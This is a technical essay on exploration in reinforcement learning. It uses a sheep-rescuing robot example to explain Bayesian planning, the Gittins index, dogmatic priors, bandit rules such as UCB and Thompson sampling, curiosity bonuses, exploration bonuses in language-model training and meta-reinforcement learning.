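Seven times in ten, the robot loses six sheep on the experiment and finds a dead end. A robot that had the map from the start would rescue 11.8 sheep on average even in the first round. Without the map, the robot rescues 4.2 fewer on average in that round, and no fewer in later rounds. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with a racing car on a track that may be slippery. A driver who doesn't know the track does best by first braking a few times to test the grip, even though this slows the first run.

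### What changes the answer

The robot's horizon affects how unlikely a lead can be and still deserve a try. If the fork is a shortcut with probability $p$, a first try costs $6-12p$ sheep and gains $6p$ in each later round. With $N$ rounds to go, it is therefore worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{1}{N+1}$$

On a single trip, the robot should try a fork only if the odds are better than even that it isn't a dead end. With 9 rounds left, it needs only a 10 percent chance, and with 99 rounds left, it should try a fork that is 98 percent likely to be a dead end. With endless rounds and a discount factor of γ, the threshold probability is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 at γ = 0.9.

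Lidayan and colleagues give a similar example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed supplying 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush has a 10 percent chance of supplying 150 units per step and otherwise supplies none, and each move between the plants uses 5 units. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420 units, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. If the discount factor is below about 0.82, the caterpillar should stay on the weed.

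Trying the fork also makes sense only if the map stays accurate for long enough. Suppose a flood may remake the landscape between rounds, giving the fork a fresh 30 percent chance of being a shortcut, and the robot can see when this has happened. Then the chance that the landscape survives from one round to the next acts like a discount factor on what the robot has learned. Even a robot that cares equally about all future rounds should try the fork only if that chance is above 4/7. If a flood remakes the landscape after every round, the robot should never try the fork, however many rounds there are.

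Memory is just as important. A robot that can't remember earlier rounds has to treat every visit to the fork the same way, so it averages 10 sheep a round if it never takes the fork and 7.6 if it always does. To average 11.8 from the second round on, it needs a policy that depends on what happened in the first round. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) makes the general point that the best exploring policy depends on the past, but can be written as a rule that uses only the current state if that state includes the agent's beliefs.

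A robot with a memory also needs to plan to use it. Suppose a robot always picks the policy with the best average under its current beliefs, as if it were going to follow that policy forever. It compares 10 sheep a round from the known path with 7.6 from the fork, and stays on the known path even if it has a million rounds left. It would switch to the shortcut if it found it, but it leaves this out of its calculation. Lidayan and colleagues call such agents *certainty-equivalent*, and write that the best planner "must plan through its own learning". Their certainty-equivalent caterpillar values moving to the bush for good at 280 and staying on the weed at 420, so it never finds out what the bush has.

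Finally, the robot has to be uncertain about something that could affect a later choice. As *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, the best exploration ignores everything else. But more facts become relevant when the robot has many rounds ahead. For example, knowing where the wolf sleeps could help a robot that will return tomorrow, though it may not matter to one making a single trip.

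### The Gittins index

So far the robot has had one unknown path. With several, it also has to decide which to try first. This is a version of the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payout rates the gambler doesn't know. The problem had a reputation for being unsolvable. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story about an eminent researcher who was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. He replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

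In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins solved the problem of choosing repeatedly among uncertain options when the options are independent of one another. His method gives each option a number, now called its *Gittins index*, and the agent always chooses the option with the highest index. If the only alternative to an option were a fixed reward, the agent should try the option when that reward is small and take the reward when it is large. The option's index is the reward at which both choices are equally good.

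For the fork, let the alternative be a path that is certain to save λ sheep every round. The robot can try the fork once, keep using it if it is a shortcut, and otherwise take the certain path from then on. This is exactly as good as taking the certain path at once when

$$\lambda=\frac{7.6-2.8\gamma}{1-0.7\gamma}$$

If the robot cares only about the present round (γ = 0), the index is 7.6, the fork's average. At γ = 4/7 the index is 10, which is why the robot was indifferent between the fork and the known path. At γ = 0.9 it is 13.7, so the robot should prefer the untried fork even to a path that reliably saves 13 sheep. This index exceeds the average by 6.1 sheep only because the robot can keep using the fork if it turns out well and abandon it if it doesn't.

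If we add a second fork that saves 13 sheep with probability 0.6 and 7 otherwise, its average is 10.6, better than both the first fork and the known path. But at γ = 0.9 its index is only 12.6, below the first fork's, so the robot should try the first fork first. Calculating both orders confirms this: starting with the first fork gives a discounted total of about 124.4 sheep, and starting with the second gives about 123.2. The first fork is worse on average, but it saves more sheep if it turns out to be good, and the robot can switch to another path if it doesn't.

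The most valuable single experiment isn't always the right one to start with either. Scully and Terenin show this with a puzzle from economics in which you may open any number of boxes but keep the contents of only one. One box is already open and contains 10. One closed box contains 14 or nothing at even odds, another contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, and opening either costs 1. If you could open only one more, the first would be the better choice, because it improves your expected result by 1 and the second by only 0.6. If you can open both, starting with the first gives 11.3 on average and starting with the second gives 11.4. The boxes' indices are 12 and 13, so opening the box with the higher index first gives the correct order without comparing whole plans.

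The theorem requires that the agent work on one option at a time, that the other options stay unchanged in the meantime, and that a result from one reveal nothing about the rest. The sheep landscape could easily break these conditions. If the same farmer laid out both forks, a dead end at one makes a dead end at the other more likely. Restoring the view from the rise would also break them, because the robot could then choose whether to look before taking the fork. Scully and Terenin call this complication "optional inspection", and say that the index can still guide good decisions there but is no longer guaranteed to give the best ones.

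### Why exact planning is rarely possible

In principle, the robot could solve any finite version of its problem by working backwards, as in the table above. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes this method for belief states in general. But the number of belief states grows exponentially with the number of forks. One fork gives three, since the robot may know that the fork is a shortcut, know that it is a dead end, or not know. Twenty independent forks give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, even though the robot can settle each fork with a single trip.

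If trips give only partial evidence, the robot has to keep track of much more. With four possible moves and four possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion possible ten-step histories. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the number of combined states and beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which makes exact solutions infeasible for large problems. But exploration is most worthwhile when the horizon is long. Practical agents therefore rely on approximations, and the exact equation serves mainly as a standard for judging them.

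### When the best planner stops exploring

Even an agent that could solve the equation exactly wouldn't explore forever. In the two-round sheep game, the robot never tries the fork, so it may miss a shortcut, but this isn't a mistake given what it knew.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out an example with an endless horizon. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1/2 or test an uncertain one. The uncertain action either never pays, or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it never pays and a 1/4 chance that it pays from the beginning, with the remaining 1/4 spread over all later starting steps. This resembles the sheep game with a fork that is blocked now but may open some day. The payoffs 0, 1/2 and 1 are evenly spaced, as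 are 4, 10 and 16 sheep.

The discount factor is 0.9, and the values are scaled so that receiving 1 at every step is worth 1. An agent that never tests gets 0.5. Suppose instead that it tests once, at the first step. With probability 1/4 the test succeeds, and the agent gets 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one payment and goes back to the safe action, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

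$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875$$

so an early test is better than none. It isn't the best possible plan, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it is. If the agent can test only once, it does better to wait until the third step, when the uncertain action is more likely to have started paying. That plan is worth about 0.627. The planner therefore has to decide when to explore as well as whether to.

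Now suppose that the agent tests at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will never pay rises from 1/2 to 102/103. Even if another test were certain to succeed in the one remaining case in 103, its value would be at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

This is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent should stop testing. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the safe action gives no evidence about the other one and the agent's probabilities never change again. A test is worthwhile on its own only if its chance of success is above 1/11, the same threshold as for a robot at the fork with this discount factor.

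The agent estimates a 1 in 103 chance that it will take the worse action for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping exploration can still be reasonable, partly because they prove that in dangerous environments, agents that keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. A planner that maximizes expected reward can accept a small chance of permanent ignorance when removing it would sacrifice too much reward, but how sensible this is depends on how good its probability estimates are.

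### Beliefs that end exploration too early

Suppose the robot has 20 rounds ahead of it and thinks the fork has a 1 percent chance of being a shortcut. The threshold is 1/21, or almost 5 percent, so the robot never tries the fork, and nothing it sees on the known path will correct its estimate. If forks like this one are actually shortcuts 30 percent of the time, the robot gives up nearly 32 sheep on average.

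The opposite mistake is less harmful in this game. A robot that is far too hopeful about a dead end loses six sheep, discovers its error, and returns to the known path. A robot that is far too gloomy about a real shortcut loses six sheep in every round. Acting on a hopeful belief tests it, while acting on a gloomy one avoids the test. (This is a point in favor of optimism only when the robot can recover from being wrong, and it can't recover from running into the bomb.)

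Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how bad this can get, using *AIXI*, an idealized agent that Hutter had proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. *Embedded Agency* gives its rule for choosing an action at step $k$, when its life ends at step $m$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

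The last sum covers every program $q$ that outputs the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when run on a general-purpose computer $U$ with the agent's actions $a$ as input. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over what the agent might see and choosing the best action in response. This is the same backward calculation as the sheep robot's, but it covers all computable worlds instead of two kinds of fork. AIXI may explore, since information can raise its later rewards, but again the formula includes no reward for information itself. No computer could run AIXI, so it serves only as a theoretical model.

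The weights depend on the choice of computer $U$, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts sees only the results of what it does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to construct a prior (the probabilities an agent starts with) that they call *dogmatic*.

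For the sheep robot, the construction works as follows.

1. Pick any computable policy, such as "always take the known path".
2. Take an ordinary prior over all computable worlds, and add one more world. In this world everything looks just as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the robot follows the policy. If it ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on, which here means that the wolf eats every sheep in every future round.
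3. Give the added world ten times as much weight as the ordinary prior, or about 91 percent of the total.

While the robot stays on the known path, the added world and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Leaving the path has at most a 1 in 11 chance of bringing any reward, so the robot would expect to save fewer than two of the twenty sheep per round. The known path saves ten, so the robot stays on it forever. It would leave only if it came to expect almost nothing from the path. The robot never runs an experiment, even though every step of its reasoning is correct by the standards of expected utility and Bayes' rule.

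Leike and Hutter prove that such a prior exists for any computable policy, however poor. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime, under which all policies look equally good and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result about dogmatic priors to other classes of environments.

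One could object that nobody would give an agent such a strange prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their priors should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate to and from some standard computer doesn't rule out the dogmatic prior. With the weights used here, a program for the standard computer needs at most four extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and the translation in the other direction is short if the policy is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard computer.

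The result doesn't apply to every problem. The dogmatic prior works by making the agent believe that one wrong step would be irreversible. Threats about the distant future don't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences. Another exception is the class of Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. The Bayesian planner's results then approach the best possible, because no mistake is permanent and the planner becomes increasingly willing to spend time learning.

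More exploration than the agent's own calculation recommends can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. However, a dogmatic robot that stays on the known path cannot tell whether its fears are foolish or correct. Leike and Hutter object that one agent designed to explore enough in all computable environments has to take actions that it expects to lead to extreme losses or danger. They leave open what a good standard for such agents would be.

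## Exploration rules used in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learners estimate how much reward each action leads to and correct the estimate after each try, rather than keeping a probability for every way the world might be. The simplest way to use these estimates is to be *greedy*, which means always taking the action with the highest estimate. Like the certainty-equivalent robot described earlier, a greedy robot never tries the fork.

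Bad luck can also trap a greedy learner. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated learner that chooses repeatedly among three options, which give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner initially estimates each probability at 0.5. If it begins with the worst option and is rewarded twice, its estimate for that option rises while the other two stay at 0.5. It then keeps choosing the worst option, and because the estimate settles near 0.7, it never learns that the others are better.

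Researchers have devised several rules that get a learner to try other actions without solving the full planning problem.

### Random actions

Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the learner takes the action it currently estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With ε = 0.1 and two paths, the sheep robot takes the fork in 5 percent of rounds, so it first tries the fork in round 20 on average. Once it knows where the fork leads, it still takes the worse path 5 percent of the time, which loses an average of 0.3 sheep per round for as long as the game lasts.

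Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, measure such losses as *regret*, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. With a fixed ε, regret grows in proportion to *n*, the number of tries so far. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, regret grows only logarithmically. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule can do better than logarithmic growth across problems of this kind.

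The shrinking version is hard to set up because its guarantee holds only if the designer knows roughly how far apart the two best options are. Auer and colleagues compared several rules on seven sets of slot machines over 100,000 plays. A well-tuned shrinking ε did best on most sets, but no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance usually dropped quickly when the setting was wrong. The rule also did worse on some sets with many poor machines, because it spreads its random tries equally across all machines, even those the learner already has good reason to avoid.

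### Optimism about the unknown

An *upper confidence bound* rule gives each option credit for being little known. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, presents a version that goes back to Agrawal's work of 1995. The learner tries every option once and after that always picks the one with the highest score:

$$\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1; $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried that option; and $t$ is the total number of tries. The square root is an *exploration bonus*, an extra score that leads a learner to try actions it knows little about.

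Suppose that after 100 tries, one option has averaged 0.60 over 90 tries and another has averaged 0.50 over 10. The bonuses are √(9.21/90) ≈ 0.32 and √(9.21/10) ≈ 0.96, so the scores are 0.92 and 1.46, and the learner picks the second option. If that option's average stays at 0.50, the learner will pick it 44 times in a row before going back to the first.

The score of 1.46 is higher than any option's true average could be, because the formula uses a bonus large enough to make it very unlikely that a good option is ruled out by mistake. For a given number of tries, the chance that an option's observed average falls short of its true value by as much as the bonus is at most 1/*t*⁴, or one in 100 million at *t* = 100. This lets Auer and colleagues prove logarithmic regret knowing only the range of the options' rewards. If two options differ by 0.1, their bound implies that the learner will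 pick the worse one at most about 11,000 times in a million tries. With ε fixed at 0.1, the epsilon-greedy rule would pick it at least 50,000 times on average.

Like the Gittins index, the score exceeds an option's average by more when the learner knows less about that option. But the formula doesn't account for how many rounds remain or how likely the option is to be good, and it treats every result as a noisy sample. In the sheep game, with the number of sheep divided by 20 to fit the scale, a robot using this rule would visit a dead end nearly 80 times in its first 1,000 rounds. The exact planner goes there once, because it knows that the fork leads to the same place every time.

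Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, apply optimism to tasks with many states. Their algorithm keeps a complete world model, most of which is wishful at first:

1. Mark every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues.
2. Compute the best plan for the next *T* steps in this model, and follow it.
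3. Record the results. After enough tries of an action, mark it as known, replace the wishful entry with what actually happened, and plan again.

If the plan uses only known actions, the model is accurate about those actions, and no plan that uses unknown actions looks better even under the most optimistic assumptions. If the plan includes an unknown action, the agent has a good chance of learning something. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's words, the plan is therefore "always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning".

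The number of steps needed to get close to the best achievable reward is polynomial in the number of states, among other things, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task, but it can still be enormous. With 20 states, a *T* of 20 and an allowed error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the algorithm's formula requires the agent to try an action about 4 trillion times before marking it as known. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always recognizes which state it is in and knows the maximum reward, and it is mainly of interest where the agent can reach any state from any other.

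The sheep robot needs to try the fork only once, since the result never changes. R-max would try it in the first round whatever the odds. If the fork had a 1 percent chance of being a shortcut and ten rounds remained, trying it would lose 5.3 sheep on average. An R-max robot would also walk into an unfamiliar bomb, because it assumes that anything unfamiliar gives the maximum reward.

### Acting on a random guess

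*Thompson sampling*, or posterior sampling, comes from a rule William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments in clinical trials. The agent draws a possible world at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world, so it chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. It then updates its beliefs on the result and draws again.

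Russo and colleagues use three options to illustrate how Thompson sampling differs from random exploration. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second and third have the same success rate so far, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could easily be better. When an epsilon-greedy learner explores, it is as likely to try the second as the third. Thompson sampling chooses the first, second and third with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

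In the sheep game, the robot draws a world with a shortcut 30 percent of the time, so it takes the fork with probability 0.3 in each round until it has tried the fork once. The table compares this rule with the others. All the robots start with the same beliefs, and ε is 0.1.

| Rule | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.0 | 100.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 19.8 | 102.0 | 1,117.8 |
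| Thompson sampling | 19.3 | 109.8 | 1,171.6 |
| R-max | 19.4 | 113.8 | 1,175.8 |
| Exact planning | 20.0 | 113.8 | 1,175.8 |

Thompson sampling does almost as well as exact planning over 100 rounds, but does worst over two, because it doesn't account for whether enough rounds remain to use what it learns. R-max matches the exact planner in the longer games only because trying the fork immediately happens to be the best first move in those games.

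Both rules do worse if the robot can climb the rise again. The best plan for several rounds is then to spend a minute of the first round looking, which saves 3.2 more sheep on average than finding out by taking the fork. But climbing would be a waste of time for a robot that already knew whether the fork was a shortcut or a dead end. A robot that acts as if it knew will therefore never climb, and neither will one that assumes the fork is excellent. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this kind of limit in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, noting that in some problems with complex information structures, other methods can explore much more efficiently than Thompson sampling or upper confidence bounds.

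### Twenty forks in a row

Random exploration fails badly when a reward depends on a long series of correct choices. Suppose the robot must take the correct branch at each of 20 forks to reach the sheep. A wrong turn leads back to the barn and ends the *episode* (one complete attempt at the task). A robot that chooses at random gets all 20 forks right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

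Epsilon-greedy exploration can be even worse if wrong turnings offer small rewards, such as a stray lamb behind each one, because the greedy choice will then be wrong at every fork. With ε = 0.1, the robot takes each correct turning with probability 0.05 and gets through all 20 forks about once in 10²⁶ episodes.

A robot that explores systematically needs at most 21 episodes. It follows the turnings it knows to be right until it reaches a fork it hasn't solved, then tries one side. If that side is wrong, it takes the other in the next episode. R-max explores this way because its model assigns the maximum reward to each untried turning, and it plans the whole route there.

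Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that takes into account how an action affects what the agent can learn later. They contrast it with random exploration and *myopic* exploration, in which an agent experiments only if the next result will be informative. A myopic robot would not walk through ten familiar forks just to explore the eleventh, because the first ten teach it nothing. Random and myopic exploration can both require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of states.

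Planning helps here because the robot finds out about each mistake immediately. If every route led to a different field and only one field had sheep, there would be about a million fields to search, and even the best search would take half a million episodes on average.

Thompson sampling can explore deeply if the agent keeps the same guess about the world for a whole episode. A robot in the middle of a long ridge might think the sheep are at one end but not know which. If it draws a new guess at every step, it will keep turning round, but if it draws one per episode, it will walk all the way to an end. Drawing a guess about the whole world is impractical in large tasks, so Osband and colleagues have the agent draw a random but plausible set of reward estimates and act greedily on them. For a version with a separate estimate for each state and action, they prove that average regret grows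 no faster than $H\sqrt{SAHL}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $L$ the number of episodes. Longer tasks therefore slow learning, but not exponentially.

Random exploration is still common because it is easy to add to a learning algorithm. Osband and colleagues note that famous programs for backgammon, Atari games and Go succeeded with naive exploration, but needed enormous amounts of data. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot herding real sheep can't fail a million times while it learns.

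### Paying the learner to be curious

An upper confidence bound affects only which option the learner picks, and the learner still counts its success in sheep. Another approach adds the bonus to the reward itself:

$$r=r^{e}+\eta\,r^{i}$$

Here $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is a bonus for exploring, and η sets how much the bonus counts. An ordinary learning algorithm then learns to seek novelty the same way it learns to seek sheep, including through long series of actions. In the terms used earlier, this is intrinsic curiosity, although designers usually want it only to help with the task.

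The oldest kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. A typical formula is β/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus falls to half its initial size by the fourth visit and to a tenth by the hundredth. This doesn't work directly in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice in the same form. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues instead derived "pseudo-counts" from a model of how familiar each screen was. Osband and colleagues object that such a model may measure similarity in ways unrelated to the task. It might treat a screen with a key as familiar because only a few pixels have changed.

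Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of curiosity-driven exploration in 1991. In a common version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and the size of its error is the bonus. As it learns to predict a place, the bonus for visiting it disappears. Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 with their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which predicts only the features of the next observation that help infer which action the agent took. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced *random network distillation*, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction is poor for observations unlike those the agent has already seen, so the error measures novelty.

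These methods became known largely through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of exact moves before scoring any points. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) credits ideas from the study of human curiosity with scores on this game higher than any earlier agent's, citing Bellemare and Burda. The game is well suited to such bonuses because scoring mostly requires finding new rooms. Success there doesn't show that novelty is a good guide in a landscape where most new things are irrelevant.

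### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. The standard example is a television that shows random static. The agent can't learn to predict the next picture, so its error stays high and it keeps collecting the bonus by watching the screen.

Suppose a lamp in the barn flickers at random, and the designers give the robot a bonus worth 12 sheep for each round in which it meets something it can't predict. The known path saves 10 sheep but earns no bonus, because the robot can already predict it. The robot therefore earns more by watching the lamp, and the wolf eats all the sheep. The robot is correctly following the reward its designers chose, which favors the lamp.

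The remedies already mentioned only partly help. Pathak's module would ignore the lamp, because the flicker doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the robot could change the flicker by pressing a button, the module would track it again, because the flicker would help identify which action the robot took. Random network distillation doesn't require the agent to predict the future, but a television that keeps showing new pictures could still earn it novelty rewards for a very long time.

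A simple alternative is to shrink the bonus over time. If the bonus halved every round, the lamp would be worth 12 sheep in the first round and 6 in the second, and the robot would go back to the sheep after losing one flock. But a fixed schedule reduces the bonus whether or not the agent has found what it needs. In a larger landscape, the bonus might fade before the robot reached the shortcut.

A more precise remedy separates *epistemic* uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by collecting data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Caron and colleagues do this by rewarding expected information gain:

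$$\mathrm{EIG}=H\bigl[p(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)]\bigr]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. The formula takes the agent's total uncertainty about the next state $s'$ and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew θ.

Let θ be the unknown probability that the lamp is lit at any moment, with all values equally likely at first. The robot starts with one bit of total uncertainty about whether the lamp will be lit at the next observation. Knowing θ would reduce this to 0.72 bits on average, so the first observation is expected to provide 0.28 bits of information about θ. After 100 observations, half of them lit, the total uncertainty is still one bit, but the expected information gain from another observation has fallen to about 0.007 bits. The robot would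 therefore stay at the lamp forever if it received a bonus for total uncertainty, but a bonus for information gain would soon become negligible.

Computing this exactly is too slow for large models, so Caron and colleagues also use a group of neural networks trained to predict the same environment. More data would help where the networks disagree, but not where they all predict the same randomness.

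One test of the idea used a noisy version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each run had a limit of 1,000 steps. An agent that planned ahead in its learned model with the information-gain bonus reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs when the noise varied from place to place, and in 17 of 20 when it was constant. With a bonus for total uncertainty, the same planner reached it in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. When the noise was constant, agents that got the same bonuses but did not plan ahead never reached the goal. In separate maze tasks, planning without the bonus also gave little improvement, so the advantage seems to come from combining planning with the bonus. These are small simulated tasks, and the method takes much more computation than a simple bonus.

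Howard's objection to Shannon's measure applies to information gain too, since the bonus doesn't depend on whether the information helps save sheep. For example, the bonus for exploring an empty barn fades once the robot has learned the layout, but by then the robot may have lost many sheep. Ady and colleagues draw a related contrast with *specific curiosity*, the desire for a particular piece of information, which ends when the person gets it. Someone who has finished a mystery novel doesn't read it again to learn who did it. Ady's team built a simple grid-world agent whose curiosity has a particular target and stops once the agent reaches it, though the target need not be useful for any other task.

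### Bonuses in training language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems faces a problem similar to the 20 forks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that typically only the final answer earns a reward, not the steps before it. But a model already trained on large amounts of text doesn't start by choosing steps at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9, it reaches the correct answer about 12 percent of the time, which is often enough to learn from.

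The model may settle too early on a few ways of answering. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes how training on accuracy alone can cause performance to level off or fall. Its method gives extra credit, up to a limit, to steps where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often the model had used each line of reasoning. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most answers landed in the same or neighboring cells, so the counts said little about novelty. They then used the model's own surprise. Their bonus *B* is higher when the answer the model has just written was improbable by its own estimate, averaged over the words or word fragments. The adjusted reward is

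$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it, and $\omega_t$ sets its weight at each stage of training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 4 and the weight is 1. An unusual correct answer can then earn up to 1.25. A confident wrong answer stays close to −1, and an unusual wrong one can't do better than −0.75. The cap is there to prevent the model from earning a good score by writing strange nonsense.

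Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The weight's schedule made a large difference:

| Bonus | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 |
| Weight falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Weight falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Weight stays high, then drops in steps | 50.6 |

The constant bonus did not improve average accuracy. On the three sets where Dai and colleagues also checked whether at least one of 16 attempts was correct, it did worse than no bonus. This fits the argument that a lasting bonus competes with the task, although the differences are small. On the two sets taken from AIME, a competition for high-school students, the best schedule gained about 2.5 percentage points, or less than one extra problem out of 30.

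The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Without it, the model gradually became equally confident in both. Dai and colleagues attribute this difference to the bonus giving confident wrong answers a lower score than hesitant ones.

They also tested a bonus based on disagreement, much like the one for Mountain Car. Several estimators predicted the reward for a partly written answer, and the model got extra reward where they disagreed. With 16 estimators, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent under a different training algorithm. The disagreement fell during training, so this bonus shrank partly by itself.

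Researchers disagree about whether counting can still work for language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that curiosity modules and posterior sampling need extra networks, which become awkward to train at this scale. It uses an *elliptical bonus* instead:

$$\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents an answer, and Λ summarizes the lists for earlier answers. The bonus is large if φ points in a direction that few earlier answers share. If every answer had its own direction, the formula would reduce to roughly 1/√*N*, the count-based bonus. Dai and colleagues object that inverting Λ takes too much computation when the lists are long, and that a single list captures too little of a long chain of reasoning. The second objection depends on how good the representation is, and their failed test used only one way of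 grouping answers.

Designers can also make the search easier instead of rewarding novelty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* includes two such methods among its five exploration strategies. In tree search, the model branches at important points in its reasoning and follows several continuations. In curriculum learning, the trainer controls the difficulty of the problems and where the model starts. For the robot with 20 forks, the trainer could start it just before the last fork, then move the starting point back one fork at a time. The robot would have only one new fork to solve at each stage, but the trainer would need to know where the sheep are.

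All these bonuses require the designer to choose their size, their timing and what counts as new. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) use another learning process to make those choices. They train one network to give rewards that help a second, untrained network learn a task quickly. In their tasks, a simulated robot arm has to reach a point, close a door or press a button. After 4,000 steps of practice on a new variation of a task, arms trained with the learned rewards succeeded more often than arms trained with detailed rewards that people had designed. The reward-giving network received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded, but its own training used the detailed rewards, so the method still needs them. Other agents learn to explore without an exploration bonus by practicing on many related tasks.

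## Agents that learn to explore from reward alone

An exact planner tries the fork because it calculates that the knowledge gained will save more sheep than the trip loses. Few trained systems make that calculation, so designers add bonuses and random actions to encourage exploration. But a learner rewarded only for saving sheep might still learn to explore because doing so raises its score.

### Training on many landscapes

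*Meta-reinforcement learning* takes one policy with a memory and trains it on many related tasks, so that it can learn within each new task. Training adjusts the policy's internal settings, or *weights*. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task only by using its memory of what has happened there so far.

Suppose designers train the sheep robot on thousands of landscapes, with ten rounds in each, and the fork is a shortcut in 30 percent of the landscapes. Nobody tells the robot this figure, and it keeps no explicit belief state. Training strengthens whatever behavior saves more sheep. As in the planner's ten-round game, trying the fork once and then keeping to the better path saves 113.8 sheep on average, compared with 100 for always taking the known path. Training therefore favors the policy that explores, although the reward counts only sheep. If each landscape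 lasted two rounds, the same training would favor the known path.

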